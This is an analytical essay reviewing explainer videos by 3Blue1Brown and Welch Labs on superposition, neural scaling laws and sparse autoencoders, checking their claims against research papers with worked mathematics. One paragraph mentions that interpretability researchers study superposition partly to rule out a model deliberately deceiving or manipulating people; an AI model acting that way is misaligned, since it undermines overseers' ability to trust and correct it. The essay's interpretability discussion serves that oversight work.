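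Elhage and colleagues tested this by training networks to compute the absolute values of features. Two neurons can do this for one feature, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). A network with 40 neurons could handle 20 features if it kept them separate, but the researchers gave it 100. When the features were sparse enough, the network approximated the calculation for more features than it had neurons, and many of its neurons were polysemantic.

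In some cases two neurons worked as a pair, and the function of each would be hard to guess from looking at it alone. One neuron carried two features in unequal amounts, such as 2 and −1/2, and its output weights reversed the imbalance. This protected one feature from interference by the other but left interference in the opposite direction. The second neuron then pushed the affected output below zero, so the final ReLU set it to zero.

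Storing facts seems to require this kind of calculation. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, so Sanderson's scheme of one neuron per name would limit it to about 4.7 million names. Nanda and colleagues guess that it stores more facts than it has neurons. That alone does not rule out the scheme, because one neuron could supply many facts about the same person. But if a model needs more AND gates than it has neurons, it has to compute them in superposition. Nanda and colleagues chose facts as their case study partly because they expected superposition, and they found no way to reverse engineer the computation.

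Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which of their results would generalise to real networks, though they expected superposition itself to generalise more than the neat pentagons. By the time of Sanderson's video, there was more evidence that language models represent features as combinations of neurons. His overall account was well founded, but because it leaves out sparsity, viewers cannot tell what drawbacks superposition has or when a model would use it.

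### The demonstration that went wrong

To show how much room there is in high dimensions, Sanderson wrote a short program. It created 10,000 random directions in 100 dimensions and repeatedly nudged them to be closer to perpendicular. At the end, he showed a graph in which every angle between two directions seemed to lie between 89 and 91 degrees. In the written lesson, he says that this was a mistake. The program didn't appreciably penalise pairs that became almost identical or almost opposite, and these pairs sat at the far edges of the graph, out of view. He now thinks that what the graph seemed to show is impossible in 100 dimensions. (The lesson has "100,000" vectors at this point, apparently a slip for 10,000.)

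It is impossible by a wide margin. The proof uses a 1974 result by Lloyd Welch, an information theorist with no connection to Welch Labs.

Take N directions of length 1 in d dimensions, and put all their dot products into a square table with N rows and N columns. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself, so the diagonal adds up to N. A table made in this way has at most d eigenvalues other than zero. (Eigenvalues are numbers that measure how much a table of this kind stretches space in different directions.) They also add up to N, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all the entries. A sum of squares is smallest when the numbers are equal, so the squared entries add up to at least

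d × (N/d)² = N²/d

Now suppose that no two different directions have a dot product larger than c, ignoring the sign. The N diagonal entries contribute N to the sum of squares, and the remaining N(N − 1) entries contribute at most c² each. Therefore

N²/d ≤ N + N(N − 1)c²

As long as dc² is less than 1, this rearranges to

N ≤ d(1 − c²) / (1 − dc²)

For angles between 89 and 91 degrees, c is the cosine of 89 degrees, or 0.01745. With d = 100, the limit is 103.1, so at most 103 directions fit, three more than if they all had to be exactly perpendicular. Sanderson claimed almost a hundred times as many.

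Sanderson and Sun also changed the example of "nearly perpendicular" from 89–91 degrees in the video to 85–95 degrees in the lesson. For the wider range, c is 0.08716 and the limit is 412, which is well above 100 but far below 10,000.

The same inequality explains what the program did. With 10,000 directions in 100 dimensions, the average squared dot product between two directions must be at least 0.0099, and for random directions it is 0.01. Sanderson's starting point was therefore almost as good as possible on average, and the program could improve most pairs only by making others much worse. For the rest to fit between 89 and 91 degrees, at least 480,000 of the 50 million pairs would have to lie outside that range. The lesson describes them as a few pairs, and they are under 1% of the total, which makes them easy to miss on a graph that zooms in on the middle.

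### Why the claim holds for GPT-3

The mistake spoils the illustration but not the general claim, because 12,288 dimensions behave very differently from 100. The chance that two random directions have a dot product beyond c, in either direction, is at most

2e^(−dc²/2)

For the range from 85 to 95 degrees and GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, this is about 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰. Ten billion directions form about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, so a random set of ten billion would contain about 0.5 pairs outside the range on average. Because this average is below 1, some sets contain no such pairs, so at least 10¹⁰ nearly perpendicular directions fit into GPT-3's residual stream without a program to arrange them. In 100 dimensions, about 38% of random pairs would fall outside the same range.

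Placing the directions one at a time gives an even larger number. Each one rules out at most 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ of all directions, so there is room for at least about 10²⁰ of them. This is consistent with the lesson's figures of well over 40 billion and probably more than 10¹⁷, which a viewer, Nick Yoder, sent to Sanderson.

The random method gives roughly e^(dc²/4) directions in a space with d dimensions, so the number of directions grows exponentially with d. Multiplying d by ten raises that number to the tenth power, which supports Sanderson's remark that a space ten times larger has room for far more than ten times as many ideas.

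The range of angles matters just as much, however. For the video's range of 89 to 91 degrees, randomly chosen vectors don't outnumber a perpendicular set until there are more than 150,000 dimensions. Yoder puts the point where things become interesting at 250,000. These are not hard limits, since the Welch bound stops restricting the number of vectors at about 3,300 dimensions, and careful placement may do much better than chance in between. But the video's figures don't establish that GPT-3 benefits at that range of angles.

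Having room for ten billion directions also doesn't mean a model can use them all at once. If k features are active along random directions, their combined interference with any other feature is typically about √(k/d). With 100 active features in GPT-3, this is 0.09, small compared with a signal of 1. With 5,000 it is 0.64, and the network could hardly detect which other features were present. A model could therefore have exponentially many features available, but only if they are sparse, with relatively few active in any one place. Sanderson gives viewers the exponential number, which is much more surprising, but not this limit.

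### How certain the two versions sound

The lesson explains the same material as the video, but with fewer qualifications. In the video, Sanderson calls superposition a "hypothesis" that might help explain why models are hard to interpret and why they scale well. In the lesson, he calls it an idea that might help explain these things. He says in the video that language models "might benefit" from giving independent ideas nearly perpendicular directions, while the lesson states as fact that they do. The lesson also omits the phrase "at least in principle" from the introduction to the Michael Jordan example.

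These are small edits, typical of turning speech into prose. Sanderson and Sun kept the statement that facts remain a partly unsolved problem and the warning that single neurons rarely have clean meanings. But the change from "might benefit" to "benefit" matters, because mathematics shows only that the room exists. Whether a trained model uses it is an empirical question. The lesson is more careful than the video about the geometry, where Sanderson found an error, but less careful about language models.

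Both versions say that superposition might help explain why larger models perform better. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) explored this separate question with small trained networks.

### A puzzle, with a tool for solving it

Sanderson presents opacity as an open puzzle. He says early on that the calculations in an MLP are simple but that interpreting them is "exceedingly challenging", and he explains both points well. He introduces superposition as a thought-provoking fact about high dimensions that he learned only while studying transformers. Nothing in the video is ominous, and neither version mentions safety.

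Elhage and colleagues studied superposition partly because they wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. One approach would be to list every feature in the model and check which mechanisms each one takes part in. If each feature had its own neuron, researchers could start by going through the neurons. Superposition removes that option, and it also makes it harder to find dangers that nobody has thought to look for. Sanderson's subject is how models store facts, so he didn't need to cover this, but a viewer would not learn from him that Anthropic considers superposition an obstacle to making AI safe.

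He is also more hopeful than his sources about what comes next. He ends the discussion by recommending sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to extract "what the true features are", and links to Anthropic's work on them. The phrase implies that a model has a definite set of true features. Elhage and colleagues struggled to define a feature, considering three definitions before settling on one they admitted was slightly circular. Under that definition, a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to.

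Sparse autoencoders may reveal that a model represents Michael Jordan or basketball at a certain point, but Sanderson opened the video by asking how the model gets from one to the other. Nanda and colleagues had not tried sparse autoencoders, but they guessed that these would not solve their problem, because knowing which features go into an MLP and which come out does not explain how thousands of overlapping neurons turn the first into the second. Their first post now opens with a greeting to visitors from 3Blue1Brown and a list of resources on interpretability. Further on, the researchers write that they would be excited to see someone explain the lookup, but suspect that it may be fundamentally uninterpretable.

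## September 2024: Welch Labs on scaling laws

On 13 September 2024, two weeks after Sanderson's video on facts, Welch Labs released *AI can't cross this line and we don't know why*. The video is about how a language model's error falls as developers use more computing power, or compute, to train it. Researchers describe this trend with scaling laws, short formulas that don't require knowing what happens inside the model. Welch's description of the video and viewers' accounts show what he covered, but not how carefully he qualified his claims. The title's claim that AI can't cross a certain line is misleading, but its claim that nobody knows why is still largely true.

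### What the line is

This error is cross-entropy loss. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.1 gives 2.30 and 0.01 gives 4.61. The model's overall loss is the average over a large sample of text. An average of 1.94 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens, because e^1.94 is about 7.

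Researchers can plot the loss of many models against the compute each has used so far in training. A small model improves quickly because each token takes little compute to process, but its curve soon flattens because it has too few parameters. A larger model's curve starts further to the right and eventually goes lower. The compute-efficient frontier is the lower edge of all the curves together. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) found it by picking the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute.

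No curve can cross the lower edge of a collection that includes it, so in one sense Welch's title is true by definition. The surprise was the edge's shape. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI. They found that the edge is close to a straight line if both axes are logarithmic, which makes it a power law:

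loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and for the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.095. The network's shape made little difference. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss.

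These laws then held for the much larger GPT-3 and GPT-4, both of which Welch covers. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (2026) points out that GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the 2020 study. For GPT-4, OpenAI extended a curve fitted to smaller models' results, and the finished model's result was very close to the prediction. The speaker in a 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes this curve as a tool OpenAI used to decide how to train GPT-4. Successful predictions are much better evidence than a good fit to existing data.

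### Why the loss can't reach zero

Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because most sentences can continue in several ways. If four words are equally likely to come next, the best a model can do is give each a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 1.39. The average of this unavoidable uncertainty is the entropy of text. *Even scaled model cannot cross the compute efficient frontier*, a viewer's rough notes apparently on this video, includes this point, so Welch seems to explain it properly.

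The 2020 formula has no such floor. With enough compute, its loss gets as close to zero as one likes. Kaplan and colleagues knew this couldn't be right, and wrote that performance must eventually flatten out, though they had seen no sign of it. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, included a floor in the formula they fitted to more than 400 models:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E should correspond to the entropy of text. The second term is the error from having a limited model and the third is the error from limited training. With the fitted values, rounded, this becomes

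loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

The formula also shows why a frontier exists. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must trade size against data. Each of these models would use 6 × 10²¹ operations:

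| Parameters | Training tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.22 |
| 3.2 billion | 316 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 2.18 |
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 0.16 | 0.34 | 2.19 |
| 100 billion | 10 billion | 0.07 | 0.65 | 2.41 |

The frontier at this budget is about 2.18, and the other models end up above it.

The two formulas predict different effects from more compute. With ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between model size and data, the DeepMind formula predicts that the loss would fall 4%, from 1.94 to 1.86. At the 2020 rate, it would fall 11%, and with about 16 times the compute it would go below the DeepMind formula's floor of 1.69. This comparison is only an illustration, because the two teams used different text and divided it into tokens differently. But if text has entropy, the straight line on Welch's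 graph must eventually bend, and Hoffmann and colleagues already saw a slight curve in theirs.

Nobody can observe the floor, because it is the loss of an infinitely large model trained on infinite data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt published five months before Welch's video, refitted the formula and estimated the floor at 1.82 ± 0.03. The increase of 0.12 is half the original formula's gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor. B rose from 411 to 2,085 ± 1,293. Replacing the original formula's rounded exponents with the fit's more precise values, 0.3392 and 0.2849, also lowers its predicted loss for Chinchilla from 1.94 to 1.92.

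Researchers are still arguing about how to fit these curves. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the original procedure, which starts a search from a grid of 4,500 combinations of values and keeps the best result. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports that the same data give different estimates depending on whether the fitting program uses the loss or its logarithm. The general shape of the curves is secure, but estimates of the entropy of text are too uncertain to quote to two decimal places.

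### Crossing the line

More compute moves a model along the line, but better methods or data can move the line itself. Welch's references include an example. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data, and developers broadly followed this approach. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the later formula gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and used about the same compute, but it had a lower predicted loss and did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

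The 2020 line also depended partly on how Kaplan and colleagues trained their models. Developers usually reduce the size of the weight updates gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule of reductions for every model, and Hoffmann and colleagues argue that some shorter runs would have reached a lower loss with a schedule matched to their length.

Welch knew about other exceptions. He ends his references with two papers from 2022 that he says "appear to pass the compute efficient frontier". He deserves credit for including them, but viewers have to open the description to learn that the video's title may be wrong.

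Such improvements are routine. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla, who runs the research group Epoch AI, says better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about three each year. At the 2020 slope, this would lower the loss at any fixed compute by about 5% a year. He also mentions that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had just trained a GPT-2 equivalent for about $700, while the original cost an estimated $100,000 in 2019. Cheaper hardware probably accounts for part of that difference.

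More recent figures support the same conclusion, though they concern running models more than training them. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6 times. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The company evidently did not expect to meet a barrier, though its spending shows only what it expected.

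The line's vertical axis shows average prediction error, so the line is not a limit on ability either. Suppose one token in a hundred is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.9. The model has more or less learned arithmetic, and its loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.11. But its average loss over all text falls by only 0.045, or about 2% of Chinchilla's loss. A small drop in loss can therefore reflect a large gain in ability, but it can also reflect something as minor as better guesses about punctuation.

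Developers can also improve a trained model without changing its position on Welch's graph. On 12 September 2024, the day before his video, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Longer reasoning uses compute after training, which the graph doesn't include.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues that the 2020 graphs show very poor returns, which logarithmic axes make look like steady progress. Halving the loss takes a million times the compute, which is indeed a poor return. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what abilities come with the lower loss, and the scaling laws do not predict that. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* similarly argues against optimists that even if scaling continues to work, it follows only that loss will keep going down.

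### How the line became a wall

In September 2024, the month of Welch's video, Jason Wei of OpenAI gave a talk on the same subject. His slides, *Intuitions on Language Models* (2024), include a sketch of loss levelling off, labelled as what does not happen. He rephrases the 2020 result as advice to expect a better model from more compute. The MIT lecturer said that the trend might saturate eventually but that "we're not really anywhere near that point". Welch described the same graph as a line that AI can't cross. His video also advertised Brilliant, which sells online courses, so he had a financial reason to want clicks.

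Some viewers took the title literally. Maso Campus' *AI can't cross this line and we don't know why*, a short blog summary of the video, calls the frontier "The AI Barrier" and describes a limit at which error rates plateau. This is close to the opposite of what the graph shows. An individual model's curve does flatten as training continues, but the frontier keeps falling across the whole range that Kaplan and colleagues studied, and this steady fall made it famous. The summary also mentions that larger models bring consistent gains, which conflicts with its description of a plateau.

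Gunther, who studies the performance of computer systems, took the idea to physicists in a March 2025 talk to the American Physical Society, and posted the slides as *Does the Efficient Compute Frontier Represent New Physics?* (2026). He cites Welch's video for the statement that nobody knows why the frontier exists, and calls the frontier an apparent "hard constraint". He concludes that it isn't a new law of nature, because a model of congested queues can produce a similar line. But his slides don't derive the exponent of 0.05 from anything about language or training, and the curves line up along the frontier after he has rescaled each of them. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that queues explain the frontier.

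Computerphile, a British channel about computer science, had used an even bolder title in May 2024, *Has Generative AI Already Peaked?* The video discusses a paper that found strongly diminishing returns from adding training data to models that recognise images. In an online discussion that appears to concern this video, commenters objected that the headline presented a result about one approach as a conclusion about AI in general, though one critic of the headline admitted to not having watched the video. Another commenter pointed out that the host had not ruled out further progress, only suggested that current methods might stagnate.

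Computerphile's title is at least phrased as a question. The video's evidence concerns a different quantity, the amount of data that image models need for each additional gain. Such slow improvement is compatible with Welch's graph, where each equal step down takes several times more compute than the last. A peak would mean that improvement had stopped, which neither video's sources showed.

### Why the slope is what it is

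The second half of Welch's title holds up much better. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason for the power law as unclear. Theorists have proposed several explanations. Welch covers one of the earliest, by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, in which the slope depends on the dimension of the data.

Handwritten digits, which the viewer's notes mention, are a good example. A 28-by-28-pixel picture is a point in a 784-dimensional space, where most points look like static. Real digits differ in a limited number of ways, such as slant, thickness and the size of a loop, so they lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions.

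Suppose this manifold has d dimensions and a network with N parameters divides it into roughly N patches. The width s of each patch is then proportional to N^(−1/d). Within each patch, the network replaces a smooth curve with a straight piece, which is off by an amount proportional to s². Squaring that error gives s⁴, so

error ∝ N^(−4/d)

In two dimensions, a network 16 times larger has patches a quarter as wide, and its squared error falls by a factor of 256. In 40 dimensions, the same increase reduces the error by only 24%. The theory thus explains slow progress on complicated data by the difficulty of covering a high-dimensional surface with patches.

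The 2020 exponent of 0.076 for model size implies that language has about 53 dimensions, and the exponent of 0.095 for data implies about 42. However, the theory describes the error that a larger model can remove, and the 2020 formula doesn't separate this from the entropy of text. The DeepMind formula separates them, and its exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 give about 12 and 14 dimensions. The estimate depends too heavily on the choice of formula to count as a measurement of language yet.

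The theory can also fail on very simple problems. In *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark trained networks to compute y = x². The input has one dimension, so the theory predicts an exponent of 4, meaning that a network ten times larger should have an error 10,000 times smaller. The actual exponent was 1, so the error was only ten times smaller. Inside the networks, they found many small parts that each happened to compute x² approximately. A wider network has more of these parts, and averaging them reduces the error, as averaging repeated measurements does.

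A rival explanation starts from the statistics of the data. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, Maloney, Roberts and Sully built a simple statistical model that has no attention mechanism and doesn't process tokens, yet reproduces the broad scaling patterns of GPT-style models. If such a simple model scales the same way, the details of transformers probably matter little to scaling. Researchers also can't tell from the pattern alone which explanation is right, since several quite different mechanisms produce power laws.

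### Superposition as an explanation

Superposition is another possible explanation, as Sanderson had suggested two weeks earlier. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT later studied the connection in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, starting from Anthropic's toy networks.

They distinguish two cases. In weak superposition, a network stores its most common features and drops the rest, and its loss depends on how common the dropped features are. In strong superposition, it stores all of them and accepts that they interfere. The average squared dot product of two random directions in d dimensions is 1/d, so doubling the width of the network halves the interference. Its loss should then fall in the same proportion:

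loss from interference ∝ 1/d

This holds for many distributions of features, which is why the title calls the scaling robust. The researchers also report that existing language models fit the pattern.

A rough calculation shows how this might connect to the DeepMind formula. Kaplan and colleagues give the number of parameters in a transformer, N, as about 12 × layers × width². If developers increase the number of layers in proportion to the width, N grows as the cube of the width, so a loss proportional to 1/width is proportional to N^(−1/3). This exponent of 0.33 is closer to DeepMind's 0.34 than one would expect from such a simple argument, but the match depends on the number of layers growing with the width. With a fixed number of layers, the exponent would be 0.5.

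If the MIT researchers are correct, Sanderson was right about superposition but emphasised the wrong part of it. He attributed the benefit of a larger model to the exponential growth in room for new features, and his video left out interference. In the researchers' account, a model already stores all the features, and a larger one does better because they interfere with each other less, a benefit that grows only in proportion to the model's width.

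Another channel presented this paper as a prediction of failure. Video Highlight's page *Why LLMs Will Hit a Wall (MIT Proved It)* has a machine-generated summary of the channel's video and the creator's own description, which links to the MIT paper. In the description, the creator claims that, according to the mathematics, AI is much closer to a ceiling than most people realised. The creator also dates the paper to January 2026, though the researchers had posted it in May 2025 and presented it at a conference that December.

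The paper gives a reason why larger models do better, but it does not prove that they will stop improving. A loss proportional to 1/d keeps falling as the width d grows, though more and more slowly. The law would break down if a model became wide enough to give every feature its own perpendicular direction, but only because there would be no interference left to cause this kind of error. The machine-made summary includes the paper's main finding, that greater width reduces interference, so the video may explain the finding adequately even though its title contradicts it.

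### Two kinds of not knowing

In his description, Welch asks whether researchers have discovered "an ideal gas law for AI". The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to any single molecule. People used it before they could derive it from the motion of molecules, and they still can't use the derivation to locate a particular molecule. The comparison suits scaling laws well because it separates the question of why a law holds from the question of what each part of the system is doing, which people can confuse when they say "we don't know why".

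The first question is why loss follows a power law. It concerns averages over many models and a great deal of text, and an answer might come from geometry or statistics. The second question, that of opacity, is what a particular model is doing when it produces a particular output. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's average loss without being able to explain any sentence it would write. Conversely, the work explaining how InceptionV1 detects curves did not show how the error of image networks depends on their size.

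Welch's video is less relevant to opacity than its title suggests. He presents the scaling laws as an open puzzle, and nothing in the available accounts indicates that he considers them dangerous. A developer who knows the expected loss of the next model still doesn't know which abilities it will have or whether it will use them as intended, and this matters more for safety than not knowing why the scaling laws hold.

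Examining a network's mechanisms can sometimes explain how it scales. Liu and Tegmark found out why their networks had an exponent of 1 by identifying the parts inside them that did the computation. However, their networks only had to square a number, and nobody has yet explained the slope for a large language model in this way. The MIT researchers' argument about interference comes closest, but it relies only on the typical angle between features and doesn't require knowing what any feature means.

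## December 2024: Welch Labs on sparse autoencoders

On 23 December 2024, three months after its video on scaling laws, Welch Labs released *The Dark Matter of AI [Mechanistic Interpretability]*, about efforts to extract understandable features from language models. The video focuses on the sparse autoencoder, the tool Sanderson had recommended in August. "Dark matter" is Chris Olah's name for the features that researchers have not yet extracted. Eight machine-generated, timestamped notes list the video's topics in order, but they don't include Welch's wording or caveats and may contain mistakes he didn't make.

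### Before the autoencoder

According to the notes, Welch mentions dark matter in the first minute and a half, then follows text through the layers of Google's Gemma. Welch next covers instruction tuning, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. Developers train the base model on examples of good answers and then reward it for answers that people prefer.

Researchers have mostly trained sparse autoencoders on something other than an assistant's conversations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a large collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, but trained most of them on base models, with one extra set for an instruction-tuned version. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Anthropic's finished Claude 3 Sonnet, but used text that included no conversations in its chat format. They had to rely on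 features from ordinary text also applying to chat. There is some support for this, since features learned from text alone also responded to pictures of the same things.

About six minutes in, Welch reaches polysemantic neurons. The notes overstate the difference between language models, whose neurons they say respond to unrelated things, and image models, whose neurons they say cleanly detect faces or cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with a neuron in an image model, InceptionV1, that responds to both cats and cars. Its example from a small language model is a neuron that responds to a messier mix of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The two kinds of model do seem to differ in degree. Olah and colleagues thought the typical neuron in InceptionV1 was understandable, whereas most of the 50 random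 neurons that Templeton and colleagues inspected in Claude were active in several unrelated contexts.

The notes also describe superposition as a hypothesis that Anthropic published in 2022 to explain why language models have more of these mixed neurons. But Olah's group had already used the word in 2020, and Templeton and colleagues trace the modern idea to even earlier work.

A neuron can also come to respond to several features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that can only be on or off. Every piece of text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise guesses among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses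 between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to both features.

The researchers had hoped to build language models with interpretable neurons. They even tried allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, which removed superposition, but the neurons were still hard to interpret. So they turned to a method that leaves the model unchanged and re-expresses its activations afterwards.

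### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a simple network that takes a list of activations, x, from the model and tries to reproduce it from a few ingredients. It has a dictionary with many more entries than x has numbers. Its first layer, the encoder, calculates how strongly each entry is present:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights for entry i and cᵢ is its bias. This is the same calculation as an ordinary neuron's, and researchers call the result the feature's activation. Each entry also has a direction dᵢ, with length 1. The second layer, the decoder, adds up these directions in the amounts that the encoder found:

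x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The constant b is the same for every input, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the squared length of the error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ determines how heavily it counts.

The penalty is necessary because a large dictionary offers many ways to write the same list. The three arrows from the superposition example add up to zero, so the autoencoder could reproduce the first arrow with one unit of it alone, or with two units of the first and one each of the second and third. The penalty is λ for the first combination and 4λ for the second, so training favors the one with a single active feature. If the model stores a few features at a time as overlapping directions, the penalty should help to recover them.

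Researchers train the autoencoder without labels such as "bridge" or "sadness", so people or other AI models have to work out afterwards what each entry responds to. Training without labels lets researchers find concepts they hadn't thought of, which would be much harder if they first had to collect examples of each one.

Finding the sparsest possible answer is extremely hard in general, and the encoder only approximates it. Bricken and colleagues considered this an advantage, because a more powerful method might find features that the model can't extract from its own activations. The encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so the model should also be able to extract any feature the encoder finds.

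### What the penalty costs

Suppose x contains a single feature with strength 1, the dictionary has an entry in exactly the right direction, and λ is 0.2. If the encoder gives the feature an activation of f, the loss is

(1 − f)² + 0.2f

The true value, f = 1, gives 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. The minimum is at f = 0.9, which gives 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, so the penalty makes the autoencoder's measurement too low.

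In this simple case, the best estimate is the true strength minus 0.1, or zero if that is negative. Strong features lose a small fraction of their strength, but a feature with strength 0.2 loses half, and any feature at or below 0.1 is estimated as zero. Templeton and colleagues think shrinkage significantly harms autoencoders, however large the dictionary.

By the time of the video, researchers had alternatives. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) uses a top-k step, which keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, activations of 0.9, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.01 become 0.9, 0.4, 0 and 0. The step limits how many features are active without penalizing their strength, so it avoids this kind of shrinkage, but it allows the same number of active features for a simple token as for a complicated one. Gemma Scope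 uses JumpReLU, which leaves an activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, so the number of active features can vary.

Sparsity can also favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose a model stores "red" and "triangle" in perpendicular directions, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate entries need a total activation of 2. A single entry for "red triangle", pointing halfway between them, gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. If red triangles are common enough, the autoencoder can reduce its loss by learning the combination as one entry, even though the model stores the two concepts separately. This is another problem with Sanderson's phrase "true features", because the training objective favours short descriptions, which may not match how the model represents the concepts.

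### Millions of features

Bricken and colleagues started with a one-layer model with 512 neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries, though they mostly studied one with 4,096. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, training dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the residual stream in the middle of the model, where they expected abstract features. In June, OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

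These totals include entries that never do anything. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was not active once in a sample of ten million tokens:

| Dictionary entries | Dead | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The third dictionary was eight times larger than the second but had only about four times as many working features. The definition of a dead feature may slightly exaggerate the waste, since a feature for something extremely rare could easily stay inactive across ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues reported few dead features even at their largest sizes, after changing their training method. Bricken and colleagues had dealt with the problem by periodically resetting dead features to match activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

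All three of Anthropic's larger dictionaries used an average of fewer than 300 features per token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance was left unexplained, so the typical error could be as large as 59% (√0.35) of an activation's typical distance from the average. A researcher who looks only at the active features may therefore miss much of the information in the activations.

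Even a small reconstruction error could matter a great deal if the model relies on the missing part. A more relevant test is to replace the model's activations with the reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the model's own loss rises. Bricken and colleagues include this among their criteria for a good dictionary, alongside features that people can interpret and that have predictable effects. But they found no satisfactory single number to show whether an autoencoder was working. Templeton and colleagues had the same difficulty. They could measure squared error and sparsity precisely, but they didn't know how to trade one against the other or whether a lower autoencoder loss meant a better explanation.

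Gemma Scope has less impressive dictionaries but far more of them, over 400 according to the notes on the video. They cover every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and some layers of the largest. Google DeepMind (2024) said training them took about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It also reported saving about 20 pebibytes of activations, equivalent to roughly a million copies of English Wikipedia. The autoencoders have hundreds of billions of parameters in total, far more than the models they are meant to explain.

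For a video maker, the public release matters more than the size. Anyone can download Gemma and its dictionaries and experiment with them, which makes Gemma a sensible choice for Welch, and someone who doubts a demonstration could try to repeat it. Anthropic did not disclose how large Claude 3 Sonnet is. OpenAI published an online viewer, but Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that it offered only 65,536 features, about 0.4% of the 16 million.

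### What a label is worth

Neuronpedia, a site for browsing these features, has a page for entry 164 of a dictionary for layer 12 of the small Gemma model. The dictionary has about 16,000 entries, and an average of 82 are active per token. An OpenAI model labelled entry 164 as references to Wikipedia and its articles. Such labels are guesses about patterns of activations, though features with names like this work well on video.

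Neuronpedia also lists a "Dark Matter" feature, in layer 18. One AI model described it as references to dark matter in various contexts, and another described it as words preceding "Matter", "Voice", "End", "Dark", "Steps", "Company" or "Host". The feature represents a topic in physics under the first description, but has more to do with predicting the next word in certain names under the second. Someone raising its activation would expect different results depending on which description they used.

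Templeton and colleagues checked their labels more thoroughly. For four features with straightforward meanings, they had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, compare about 1,000 activating passages with each label and score the match from 0 to 3. The strongest activations almost always matched. Weaker ones were less specific. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks. It was also the most active feature, on average, for the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages.

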